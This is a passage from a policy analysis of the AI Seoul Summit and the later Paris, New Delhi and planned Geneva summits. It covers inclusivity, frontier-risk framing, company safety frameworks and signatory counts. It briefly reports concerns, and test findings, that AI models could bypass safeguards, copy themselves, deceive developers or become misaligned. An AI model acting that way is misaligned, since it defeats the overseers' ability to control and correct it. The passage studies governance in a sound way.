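Cantwell-Corn also argued that even experts outside AI companies may have come to see AI as the companies do, because the companies fund much academic research and own the computing power it requires. If he is right, counting organisations overstates the variety of opinion among participants. Davies had a similar worry about the new safety institutes, whose boards had few civil society representatives. Imane Bello, who led the Future of Life Institute's work on the summits, agreed that independent experts lacked funding. She was more positive about the meetings themselves, partly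 because the United States and China sat down together there.

Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, made a different demand a week after the summit. She chaired The Elders, a group of former leaders, and said she was "deeply concerned at the lack of progress" on global AI governance. The group called for "inclusive global governance of this existential risk", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Notes on the AI Seoul Summit*. It wanted more participants rather than more subjects, which shows that it is possible to support inclusion without wanting the summits to spend less time on frontier risk.

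The organisers never fully answered the criticism about workers and campaigners. The British chair's summary, published by the UK Government, had called the Bletchley talks a "broad and inclusive discussion", and a UK government press release stressed that the signatories came "from across the globe". Both statements are about the range of countries, which was not the subject of the open letter. In Seoul, the leaders promised to bring a wide range of stakeholders into conversations on AI governance, and the UK announced £8.5 million for research that would include AI's effects on society. Neither measure gave a union or a campaign group a place in the talks, though Davies hoped the money would lead to a broader view of safety.

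### A share of the benefits or a share in the decisions

"Inclusion" in these debates can mean a share in the benefits of AI or a share in decisions about it. A country might receive training, computing power and cheap access to AI models while other governments decide which risks are acceptable, or it might have a vote on those risks and receive nothing else. Shared benefits count towards output legitimacy if they arrive, while a share in decisions counts towards input legitimacy even if the results are poor.

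In the text the Australian government published, the ministers' section on inclusivity is almost entirely about the benefits of AI. The ministers recognised that these "should be shared equitably", including with vulnerable groups. They committed to promoting AI education and saw a need for joint research and training with developing countries. This is more specific than the Seoul Declaration, but the ministers set no budget or deadline.

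The ministers at the Seoul summit came closest to offering developing countries a share in decisions when they sought "inclusive governance approaches". They would encourage these countries to take part in "joint efforts and discussions", but on speeding up progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals. The ministers' sentence does not cover safety tests or the release of dangerous models. The leaders had similarly offered stakeholders a place in "conversations".

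The Ministerial Statement's better offer to countries without a major frontier developer is, oddly, in its sections on safety. The signatories planned to identify the thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI become severe and to develop proposals before the French summit. Chile, Indonesia, Kenya and other such signatories were formally part of this work, on the same terms as the United States. If it had led to common thresholds, they would have shared in one of the most important decisions in AI governance.

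Countries without AI developers would still have had little influence over individual models. The ministers recognised a role in promoting outside evaluations of models "developed in our jurisdictions", which gives the main responsibility to the few governments that have such developers. A country where people only use a model could regulate its use, but would have to rely on others to test it.

Help with testing would have reduced that dependence. At Bletchley, the smaller group had said in a statement published by the UK Government that it would look to support testing capabilities "with developing country partners". The same ten countries and the EU did not repeat the offer in Seoul, although their annex refers to strengthening one another's capacity. Of the countries outside that group, only Kenya became a founding member of the network of safety institutes in November 2024. It joined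 through cooperation on safety rather than through any promise by leaders or ministers under inclusivity.

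## Did the new framing weaken the focus on frontier risk?

Whether the Seoul summit lost its focus on frontier risk depends partly on what focus means. It can mean how much of a summit's texts deals with severe dangers, how many concrete promises governments and companies make about them, or how much attention leaders, experts and the press give them. Seoul did better than Bletchley on promises and worse on attention. For the texts, the answer differs between those issued by the leaders and those issued by their ministers.

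### The case for dilution

Max Tegmark, a physicist who attended the Seoul summit, is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for controls on advanced AI. In an interview the Guardian published on 25 May 2024, he accused the big technology companies of drawing attention away from existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. According to the institute's summary of the interview, Tegmark saw this as a tactic to distract people and delay serious regulation. He compared it to what the tobacco industry had done for decades.

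If Tegmark is right, a company can delay regulation without denying that its product could be dangerous, simply by encouraging officials to discuss other things as well. Jobs, bias, energy use and economic growth are all proper subjects for a meeting on AI, so hardly anyone will object to adding them. But each takes up time, and governments put off a rule on the most dangerous models until the next meeting. Every year of delay is worth money to an industry that expects strict rules. Innovation is an especially useful addition for the companies because it also gives governments a reason not to regulate.

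The summit's programme gives this argument some support. Only one of the ministers' two sessions was about AI safety. The UK Government described the purpose of the other as "wider resilience against the most negative impacts of AI", so frontier risk lost time to other dangers as well as to discussion of AI's benefits. The AI Global Forum moved further from frontier risks, such as a model helping someone make a weapon. Asia Business Daily's *Global AI Experts Unite* reported that at the forum's first expert session, on digital rights, a Polish official said that teenagers in Poland used their phones for more than six hours a day.

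Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson of CSIS wrote more mildly that the dilution criticism "has some merit", because the extra topics blurred what had made Bletchley unique among many diplomatic meetings on AI. In 2024, governments could discuss digital divides at the UN, the OECD or the G20, but the summits were the only place to discuss catastrophic misuse of AI with the United States, China and the main developers all present. Time spent on digital divides in Seoul therefore took time from a discussion that governments could not have elsewhere.

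On 20 May, the day before the summit, 25 leading AI scientists published a paper in *Science* that called for stronger action. Its lead author, Yoshua Bengio, also led the summits' scientific report. According to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), the scientists thought governments had made too little progress since Bletchley, where leaders had promised to govern AI responsibly.

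The Science paper supports the view that governments were moving too slowly, but it is weak evidence against the new framing. The slow progress it describes came in the six months before the Seoul summit. For most of that time, the agenda was still narrow and the hosts were still calling the next meeting an AI Safety Summit.

Tegmark's explanation is also harder to support than his observation. South Korea had been promoting access and digital rights since 2022 for its own reasons, so company lobbying is not needed to explain the wider agenda. Companies may have welcomed or encouraged the change, but showing this would take evidence such as drafts or meeting records. Tegmark argued that policymakers could and should deal with both existing harms and growing risks, but he complained that the harms had begun to displace the risks.

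### What the ministers wrote about severe risks

The leaders' declaration names no specific danger, and its rate of "risk" words is almost two-thirds lower than the Bletchley Declaration's. The ministers wrote much more about frontier risk the next day, in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Their statement has a short preamble, a section for each of the three goals, and four closing paragraphs.

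| Heading | Paragraphs | Approximate words | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 6 | 690 | Severe risks of frontier AI, outside evaluations, duties of developers, safety institutes |
| Innovation | 4 | 345 | Public services, industry, access to AI resources, energy-efficient chips |
| Inclusivity | 3 | 265 | Shared benefits, education, research with developing countries |

The safety section takes up slightly more than half of the words under the three headings. Most of it is about frontier AI, although the ministers began it with the "full spectrum of AI risks".

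The ministers named two severe risks. A model could help a non-state group make or deliver chemical or biological weapons, or it could evade human oversight, for example by bypassing its safeguards or copying itself. The ministers also wanted more data on models with "highly advanced agentic capabilities", which can carry out long tasks with little supervision. They acknowledged the need to prevent misalignment, where a system pursues aims its makers did not intend.

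This is more precise than the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of misuse and loss of control but said little about what either would look like. However, the ministers did not list help with cyberattacks among the severe risks, even though cybersecurity had been one of the two fields of most concern at Bletchley.

In Fortune, Sloan (2024) called the ministers' plan to propose thresholds for severe risk before the French summit "a big step forward" for a "relatively timid process". But Sloan expected formal definitions of risks "that would require regulatory action". The ministers promised only to develop proposals "for consideration", and they did not say that crossing a threshold would oblige a government to act.

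The verbs in the Ministerial Statement seem firmer on innovation and inclusivity than on safety, although the length of its sections gives a different impression. The ministers wrote that they "are committed" to something four times, always under innovation or inclusivity. Under safety they "recognize", "affirm", "plan" and "aim". However, one of the four commitments is to support "an environment conducive to AI-driven innovation", and it would be hard to show that any government had failed to do that. The two pieces of work that the ministers tied to a date, the thresholds and the final version of Bengio's report, both concern the dangers of advanced AI.

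The British government also presented the ministers' meeting as a success for safety. It put severe risks in the headline of its press release and mentioned innovation and inclusivity in the third of three summary points. Before the summit, South Korea's deputy national security adviser, Wang Yun-jong, said the leaders' session would "focus more on responding to the related risks" of AI, according to Asia News Network's *AI Seoul Summit to discuss ways to make AI equitable*. The leaders may have discussed frontier risk more than they wrote about it, but other governments can cite only the written text.

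### The companies' commitments

The strongest evidence that the new framing did not weaken the focus on frontier risk is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which deal only with frontier AI and came out on the first day of the summit. Seven companies had published safety policies before Bletchley. In Seoul, 16 companies agreed to the same eight promises and to a deadline for publishing a safety framework. AGORA reproduces the eight promises in full.

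Under the central promises, a company assesses the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, then explains which safeguards will keep the risk below them. If no safeguards can do so, the company will "not develop or deploy" the model.

One threshold in OpenAI's framework, for example, is the ability to give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model with this ability without safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. A higher threshold is the ability to help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. For models that could do this, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, which matter because someone could steal a dangerous model before its release, or the company's own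 staff could misuse it.

The companies kept a good deal of freedom. They choose their own thresholds, with advice from their home governments "as appropriate". They may change their approach if they publish their reasons, and may withhold sensitive commercial information from the public. They promised less on government testing than the leading developers had at Bletchley, agreeing only that their risk assessments should consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate".

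Four more companies had joined by the deadline in February 2025. The December 2025 version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) lists twelve companies that had published a framework. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had proposed such frameworks in 2023. Ten of the twelve were among the original 16 companies, and the other two were the chipmaker NVIDIA and the start-up Magic. The original companies not on the list were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Two Chinese developers that joined later, MiniMax and 01.AI, were also missing. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also found that eight of the twenty signatories, including all three from China, had not kept the promise to publish.

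METR also compared what the twelve frameworks contain.

| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Some form of internal or external oversight | 12 |
| Protection of model weights against theft | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

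A company whose framework lacks capability thresholds may still keep its Seoul promise, because it could define thresholds in other ways, such as by estimating risk. Missing conditions for a halt are harder to excuse. All twenty signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model in the extreme case, but according to METR's comparison, only six frameworks have conditions for halting both development and deployment: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft.

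The frameworks also cover the two severe risks the ministers named unevenly. METR found that the most common concerns were biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. Only some companies dealt with models that copy themselves or deceive their developers. Meta's and G42's frameworks, for instance, cover cyberattacks and biological threats (and chemical ones, in Meta's case) but not loss of control.

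How much of this happened because of the Seoul summit is uncertain. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted frameworks before the summit, and its text drew on theirs, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* notes. The other nine companies adopted theirs later. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that companies had announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025. A deadline in February of that year would explain much of this timing. The deadline also seems to have stopped prompting new companies to publish once it passed, since twelve had published frameworks by May and the total was still twelve in December.

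Publishing a framework is also much easier than following one. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve documents on 65 criteria, with established industries such as aviation and nuclear power as their model. The scores were low, which they thought might be natural in such a young field. More worryingly, they found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

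*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for having outside reviewers check whether companies follow their frameworks. Anthropic and G42 had already promised to commission such reviews. One reason to want them is companies' uneven record on earlier voluntary commitments. A study cited in the *International AI Safety Report* update found that companies did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the twelve frameworks have a section on protecting weights, so the poor performance is probably not due to a lack of written plans.

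People who cared about frontier risk disagreed about the value of voluntary promises. In a statement reported by Tech Monitor, Bengio called the commitments "an important step forward" but said regulation would have to accompany them. Mark Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's policy director, said that "goodwill alone is not sufficient". When Computer Weekly asked the British technology department whether voluntary promises were enough, the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

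A follower of Tegmark could argue that an industry makes voluntary promises when it wants to avoid regulation. Later events count partly against this. California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that covers catastrophic risk. The EU's code of practice for providers of general-purpose models asks signatories to define measurable levels of risk. The Seoul commitments did not by themselves produce these rules. But by the time lawmakers acted, most leading developers already had the kind of document the law would require, which made it harder for them to argue that the requirement was impossible to meet.

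### The safety institutes and their changing names

Allen and Adamson counted the growth of AI safety institutes among the substantive outcomes of the Seoul summit, but it is difficult to give the summit much credit for the institutes themselves, because most were started or announced earlier. *Global AI Safety Institutes* (Yoo, Noh and colleagues, 2024) recorded that the British and American institutes began in late 2023 and Japan's in February 2024. Canada announced 50 million Canadian dollars for one in April. Only South Korea's plan became official at the summit. The leaders contributed an ambition to form a network of such institutes.

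The institutes did at least give the governments in Seoul test results of their own, which they had lacked at Bletchley. The British institute published an assessment of five unnamed language models on 20 May. It asked the models questions or gave them tasks, then measured whether they complied with harmful requests, answered correctly and finished the work. According to Yoo and colleagues' summary, some models matched PhD-level experts on questions about chemistry and biology. They had trouble with harder cyber tasks and with long tasks carried out alone. Simple tricks made most of them answer harmful questions. Those models are now long out of date, but the tests covered the same kind of danger that the ministers named two days later. The institute also released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use.

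Since then, several of these bodies have changed their names and some of their duties. The UK government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It was to focus on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, rather than bias or free speech. In June 2025, the US Department of Commerce turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which works on voluntary standards and tests models for national security risks. In December 2025, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

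The word "safety" has disappeared from all three names, and the American centre has "innovation" in its place. A critic could see this as further dilution. But in Britain, at least, the institute's duties are now closer to the original concerns of Bletchley than to the three goals of Seoul. A new government made the change in each country, so the Seoul framing is unlikely to have caused either.

### The small format and the lower attention

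Seoul did clearly worse than Bletchley on one measure, attention. Allen and Adamson reported that attendance was down and news coverage was "a bit lower". In April, sceptics still expected the summit to be a diminished and largely irrelevant successor.

The summit's format explains most of the drop in attendance and attention. Asia Business Daily's *One Day Before the 'AI Seoul Summit'* predicted a smaller meeting with less attention because the leaders would meet by video and France would soon hold a full summit in person. The newspaper also reported that two invited experts would be absent, and neither cited the new agenda as a reason. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had an injury that made flying difficult, and Linda Griffin, Mozilla's head of public policy, was concentrating on the Paris event.

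The summit was also scheduled for less than five hours (90 minutes for the leaders and three hours and twenty minutes for the ministers), compared with two days at Bletchley. The British government had said in November 2023 that the meeting would be small and virtual, months before it announced the new goals. A Seoul meeting that dealt only with frontier risk would still have been held by video and had the same competing event in Paris, so it would probably also have received less attention than Bletchley. The large, in-person summits in Paris and New Delhi are a better test of how a wide agenda affects attention to frontier risk.

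Opinions of the summit differed even within the Future of Life Institute. Imane Bello, its lead on the summits, also attended and wrote on 29 May, "I think it was a success." Tegmark worried about what governments were no longer discussing. Both can be right, since a summit can produce useful agreements while its talks move away from their original subject.

The leaders' short video call cannot explain everything that Tegmark disliked. It limited how long they could speak and how many reporters attended, but not what their officials could write beforehand. The Seoul Declaration had room for cultural diversity, the environment and six other forums, so it also had room for a sentence on biological weapons or loss of control. Ministers of all ten countries and the EU accepted such language the next day. Leaving it out of the leaders' text was a choice, and that omission fits the dilution argument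 better than any other evidence from Seoul.

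## What became of the three goals at the later summits?

Innovation and inclusivity remained goals at the Paris and New Delhi summits, though not always under those names. Safety became less prominent at each summit. The number of governments that signed grew. Ministers of 27 countries agreed to the Ministerial Statement in Seoul. The Paris statement of February 2025 had the support of 58 countries at first count, and the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 now has the support of 90.

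| | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 | Geneva, June 2027 (plans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | AI Impact Summit Declaration | No text yet; the theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust" |
| Signatories | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union at first count | 90 countries, the EU and IFAD, a UN fund for rural development | None yet |
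| Safety | One quality of good AI among several, and a short paragraph | The word is absent; "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" takes its place | "Trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI" |
| Innovation | A priority, together with avoiding market concentration | Present, mostly as local innovation | Half of the theme |
| Inclusivity | In the title | The word is absent; access to AI takes its place | Prosperity and progress "for all" |
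| Severe risk | No specific frontier risk | No specific frontier risk | None among the published priorities |
| Seoul cited? | Yes, for work on AI safety | No | Not in the published plans |

### Paris

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. Leaders attended in person, which brought back the attention the summits had lost when leaders met by video call for Seoul. The French organisers had five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI (which included safety), and global governance.

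Of the three goals, inclusivity did best. Business Standard (2025) published excerpts in which the participants called for action on inequalities and for help with AI capacity in developing countries. Some governments, foundations and companies also launched Current AI, a partnership for public-interest projects, with an initial $400 million. Neither the leaders nor the ministers had committed any money to inclusivity in Seoul. President Macron announced a larger sum for innovation, €109 billion of planned private investment, but it was only for AI in France.

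The statement lists "safe" among several adjectives, including open, inclusive, transparent and ethical. Near the end, the governments commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety and noted the voluntary commitments that companies had made there. They also promised to keep working on the risks of AI to the integrity of information. This was the closest they came to naming a danger, and it was a different kind of danger from the weapons and models escaping human control that ministers had described in Seoul.

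The Seoul ministers had planned to propose thresholds for severe risk in time for the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contains none and sets no new date. Yoshua Bengio's team did complete the other task that had a deadline, publishing the full version of its scientific report in January 2025. Unlike the thresholds, the report did not require governments to agree on which risks they would refuse to tolerate.

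China signed in Paris, though it had not signed the Ministerial Statement nine months earlier, but two of the founders of the series did not sign. China's signature is some evidence that a wider agenda can attract governments, although China had also signed the much narrower Bletchley text.

### Why the United States and Britain refused

The British government said the Paris statement did not offer enough practical clarity on global governance and did too little to address the harder questions AI raises for national security. It agreed with much of the rest and signed other agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity.

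American objections were nearly the opposite. Vice President JD Vance told the summit he had come to discuss AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. The administration never set out its objections to the statement line by line, so the speech is the best guide to them. Several parts of the statement fit badly with the speech. For example, the signatories wanted to avoid market concentration in an industry whose dominant companies are mostly American, and they reaffirmed their support for a UN dialogue on AI governance.

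A critic of the wider agenda can therefore cite Britain's refusal but not America's. Britain complained that the governments had not taken security seriously enough, whereas Vance would probably have found the statement less acceptable with more text on frontier risk. Some observers suspected that Britain was simply following Washington, but the British government denied this.

The United States and Britain, which had both refused to sign in Paris, signed the New Delhi Declaration a year later. Britain's decision is hard to reconcile with its objection that the Paris statement had too little on national security, because the New Delhi Declaration has even less. Either Britain's priorities had changed or the wording mattered less to it than it had said.

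### New Delhi

India held the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) is about 900 words long and covers seven subjects, which the hosts called "Chakras": skills, social empowerment, trustworthy systems, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth.

The text does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "frontier". It also omits "inclusive" and "inclusion", which is more surprising because it opens with the principle of welfare and happiness for all, but it expresses the idea in other words. The governments wanted AI resources to become more affordable and easier to obtain, so that all countries could "develop, adopt and deploy AI for the benefit of their citizens". They also wanted more training for workers and officials. These aims concern sharing AI's benefits, while the only mention of sharing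 decisions about AI is a general reference to cooperation among countries and other stakeholders.

Even innovation is less prominent than in the Seoul Declaration, with words beginning with "innovat-" occurring five times, or a little over 5 per 1,000 words, compared with 7.3 in Seoul. "Access" and "adopt" occur more often, eight and seven times respectively, counting related forms such as "accessible" and "adoption". Brookings, a think tank in Washington, describes the change across the summits as a move from safety to adoption, and the wording of the declarations seems to support that. A government that wants adoption cares mainly about getting existing AI into schools, farms and hospitals, which is a different aim from building more capable models.

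About 100 words deal with secure and trusted AI. The governments acknowledged that it "remains important" to understand "potential security aspects" better, but listed none. They recognised the value of voluntary, industry-led measures and of a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices. The collection might well be useful to a small country testing a hospital's chatbot, but it would be little help in deciding whether a foreign developer should release a model that could assist in making a pathogen.

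In New Delhi, several leading developers also promised to share aggregated data on how people use AI and to improve their testing in different languages and cultures. The second promise can help with safety too, because safeguards may fail in languages that developers hardly test. Unlike the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, neither promise involves a threshold beyond which a company would stop.

The United States signed the summit's declaration even though Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser who led its delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The two positions are compatible because a government could sign the declaration without giving anything up. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and "non-binding" three times, and includes a promise to respect national sovereignty. It also omits the UN dialogue, market concentration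 and human rights, all of which were in the Paris text.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group that often criticizes the industry, dismissed the New Delhi declaration as another round of voluntary promises. The Seoul texts were also voluntary, but they gave each company a document to publish and a deadline. In six places, the New Delhi signatories merely "take note" of a charter, a network, a playbook or something similar, most of which other people would have to build or use.

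### How many signed in New Delhi

News reports give 86, 88 or 91 signatories. All three figures are correct, but they are from different dates, and only some include the two organisations that endorsed the text, the EU and IFAD.

| Date in 2026 | Newly added | Countries | Countries and organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 February | | 86 | 88 |
| By 24 February | Bangladesh, Costa Rica, Guatemala | 89 | 91 |
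| Later | Colombia | 90 | 92 |

The Indian public broadcaster gave the total as 88 in News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Three days later, IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) named the three newcomers. IANS also wrote "91 countries" in the body of its report, which overstates the number of countries by two. A copy on the website of the Embassy of India, Belgrade (2026) has 89 names, including Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala, so it dates from between the counts of 88 and 91. Colombia is the only name on the ministry's present list that none of these sources accounts for, so it must have joined after 24 February.

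The identity of the 90 countries matters more than their exact number. New Delhi is a better test of the wider agenda's appeal than Seoul, because the Seoul hosts had apparently approached only about 30 countries.

| Region | Seoul Ministerial Statement | New Delhi Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 3 | 12 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 2 | 13 |
| Middle East, including Türkiye | 4 | 5 |
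| Asia and the Pacific | 8 | 21 |
| Europe | 8 | 37 |
| United States and Canada | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 27 | 90 |

The New Delhi text gained support outside the rich world. Ten African countries that had signed neither at Bletchley nor in Seoul endorsed it, among them Egypt, Ethiopia, Senegal and Tanzania. Bolivia, Cambodia, Nepal and Fiji also endorsed it. But European countries account for 29 of the 63 extra signatures, and most of them belong to the EU, which had already signed in Seoul. Nigeria and Türkiye signed in Seoul but are not on the New Delhi list. In all, 42 of Africa's 54 states are missing from it.

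It is also unclear how much of the increase the agenda explains. India has closer ties with many developing countries than Britain or South Korea do, and it kept accepting endorsements after the summit ended. The text was also easy to sign. Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine, China and the United States all endorsed it, and some of them would almost certainly have refused to sign a declaration with a firm duty to test frontier models.

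### The plans for Geneva

Switzerland's president, Guy Parmelin, announced in New Delhi that his country would host the next summit, and the United Arab Emirates is to follow in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). The Geneva meeting will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027.

The Swiss government chose its theme and two priorities in August 2026, according to the Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The first priority is AI "as a driver of prosperity and progress for all", and the second is its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. All three Seoul goals are recognisable in these priorities, with innovation and inclusivity merged into the first. Safety is mentioned again, but the priority concerns the safe *use* of AI, and some frontier risks, such as the theft of a dangerous model,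 can arise before anyone uses the model.

Swiss officials also repeat the Seoul leaders' claim that the goals belong together. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (BAKOM, 2026), the Swiss communications office's page on the summit, calls the two priorities complementary. In a speech at AI for Good, a UN technology event in Geneva, a Swiss government speaker said that responsible innovation and technological progress "reinforce one another". Neither the page nor the speech explains what a government should do when one priority delays the other, and the Seoul leaders did not explain this either.

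Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist who led the CERN laboratory until 2025, will run the preparations as the government's delegate. The main event should cost about 6 million Swiss francs, and the government has promised that sponsors will not influence the agenda or the political results. The "Road to Geneva" preparatory meetings will be open to companies, researchers and civil society, who had few places in Seoul. BAKOM says the framework can accommodate new developments, so frontier risk could still get a larger part.

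Whether it does will depend partly on Albert Rösti, the minister whose department leads the work. In July he welcomed international governance of AI provided it was "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026). Swiss MPs objected. Schurter's *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* (2026) reports that by early October, MPs from every parliamentary group were demanding that the summit concentrate on global AI risks.

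The Social Democrat Linda de Ventura and 14 colleagues have since submitted a parliamentary motion asking the government to use the summit to begin work on a legally binding international agreement on severe risks from especially powerful AI. The government opposed this, though it shared part of the concern, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). It supports a second motion, in which all the parliamentary groups ask for more ambition and matching funding.

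The Green MP Gerhard Andrey, one of that motion's backers, argued in *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* (Andrey, 2026) that the world needs a common basis for handling extreme AI risks, as it has for nuclear energy and for banks whose failure would endanger the financial system. Switzerland already hosts the Basel committee that sets bank standards, and he wants Geneva to do the same for AI. He also wants independent testing, since developers now largely check their own models. His slogan, "Innovation through Trust", makes a stronger claim than the official theme. A bridge between innovation and trust suggests that they start out apart, while Andrey thinks innovation depends on trust. Innovation depends on trust more when a hospital is choosing software than when a developer is racing a competitor to a more capable model.

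### Calls to put frontier risk back on the agenda

The most prominent call of 2026 came from outside the summits. On 21 September, just before world leaders met at the UN General Assembly, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), an appeal to keep the most advanced models under human control. In it, the signatories warned that capable systems had recently got round the safeguards in tests and exploited vulnerabilities. They asked for mandatory safety testing, shared incident reporting and possibly a UN-backed institution to oversee frontier models, according to *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

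The Finnish-language announcement by the President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), lists 22 leaders from 20 countries who had joined at the launch. The next day, The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) reported 21 countries and noted that the United States and China were missing. Without them, the group cannot require tests of most frontier models, because it has no authority where their developers are based.

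Still, Finland, Norway, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia and Latvia all backed the appeal, although none is home to a leading frontier developer and none had signed at Bletchley in its own right. Their support complicates a common argument for the wider agenda, that countries without frontier developers have little interest in frontier risk. All six had also endorsed the New Delhi Declaration seven months earlier, but they evidently did not think access and adoption were enough.

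A second initiative followed in Paris on 9 November 2026. Governments, researchers and several large AI companies pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings of serious incidents, according to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026). The pledge is much closer to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments than to the statement governments signed in Paris in 2025.

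Neither initiative belongs to the summit series. In effect, the governments most worried about frontier risk have begun to build a separate track, somewhat like the one Velasco and colleagues had proposed creating within the summits. It can move quickly and keep to one subject. Unlike the summits, though, it has no fixed place in the calendar and no standing invitation to the American and Chinese governments.

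### The UN Global Dialogue

The UN now also pursues inclusion through a larger forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which it first held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. A UN advisory body had recommended such a forum in 2024. Every member state can take part without a host's invitation, including the 118 that had joined none of the seven AI governance initiatives the body counted.

The agenda was wide but still included severe danger. According to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026), the central question was whether AI could benefit all of humanity "safely, fairly and without causing 'catastrophic harm'". The leaders in Seoul had avoided the word "catastrophic", but it appeared in the announcement of this global meeting. Organisers can therefore invite more countries without dropping frontier risk.

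Rösti also spoke there, saying that AI governance should put people at the centre and calling for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process, as Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) reported. Two days later he made his remark about minimal governance. These positions are compatible, and many governments hold both. They want a meeting that everybody may attend and that decides very little. The dialogue cannot order a company to test a model or pay for a data centre in Mozambique. For now it gives countries a part in the discussion, which most did not have in 2024.

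If the UN provides a place where every country can discuss access and capacity, one argument for keeping the summits broad becomes weaker. A host could focus on frontier risk again without shutting most of the world out of AI governance altogether.

### South Korea after Seoul

South Korea, which proposed the three goals, has kept all of them in its domestic policy under a different president. President Yoon declared martial law in December 2024 and lost office the following April. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act between those two events, and it took effect in January 2026.

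Much of the act promotes innovation through support for research, data centres, standards and small firms. It also requires companies to label AI-generated content and take extra care with "high-impact" systems, such as those used in medicine or lending. Developers of very large models, trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, must assess and reduce risks. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly 20,000 dollars, which is hardly a deterrent for a frontier developer, and the government promised companies at least a year's grace before imposing any fines. Even so, the Seoul Declaration had mentioned only a "particular responsibility" of such developers, and South Korea has turned part of it into law.

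Yoon's successor, Lee Jae-myung, has made inclusivity a theme. Lee had already argued that the state should guarantee everyone a decent minimum of things like income and housing, and his "AI basic society" extends that idea to the benefits of AI. He also kept Yoon's goal of making South Korea one of the top three countries in AI. The government added a set of AI ethics principles in August 2026.

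South Korea's example suggests that combining the three goals does not have to mean neglecting safety. But a national government can pass a law on large models and a budget for data centres in the same session, without any other government's agreement. At a summit, safety commitments need the consent of governments whose companies they would restrict.

### Did Seoul cause the shift?

Bletchley concentrated on danger, Seoul added two other goals, and the summits after Seoul had little to do with danger. This sequence suggests that Seoul caused the shift, but there are several reasons to doubt that Paris would have turned out differently without Seoul.

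France had chosen the name "AI Action Summit" before the leaders met in Seoul, and French officials were planning to make safety one of five topics. Each host sets its own agenda, and India organised its summit around seven Chakras and Switzerland around innovation and trust. The Korean and British ministers used the Seoul Declaration's three goals as headings within a day, but no later host did, which suggests that the declaration was not the model for the later summits.

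American politics changed too. The Biden administration had signed the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. Donald Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit, where his vice president, JD Vance, argued against the emphasis on safety that the earlier summits had shared. A second summit devoted entirely to frontier risk would not have prevented Trump's election, and might have been easier for Vance to attack.

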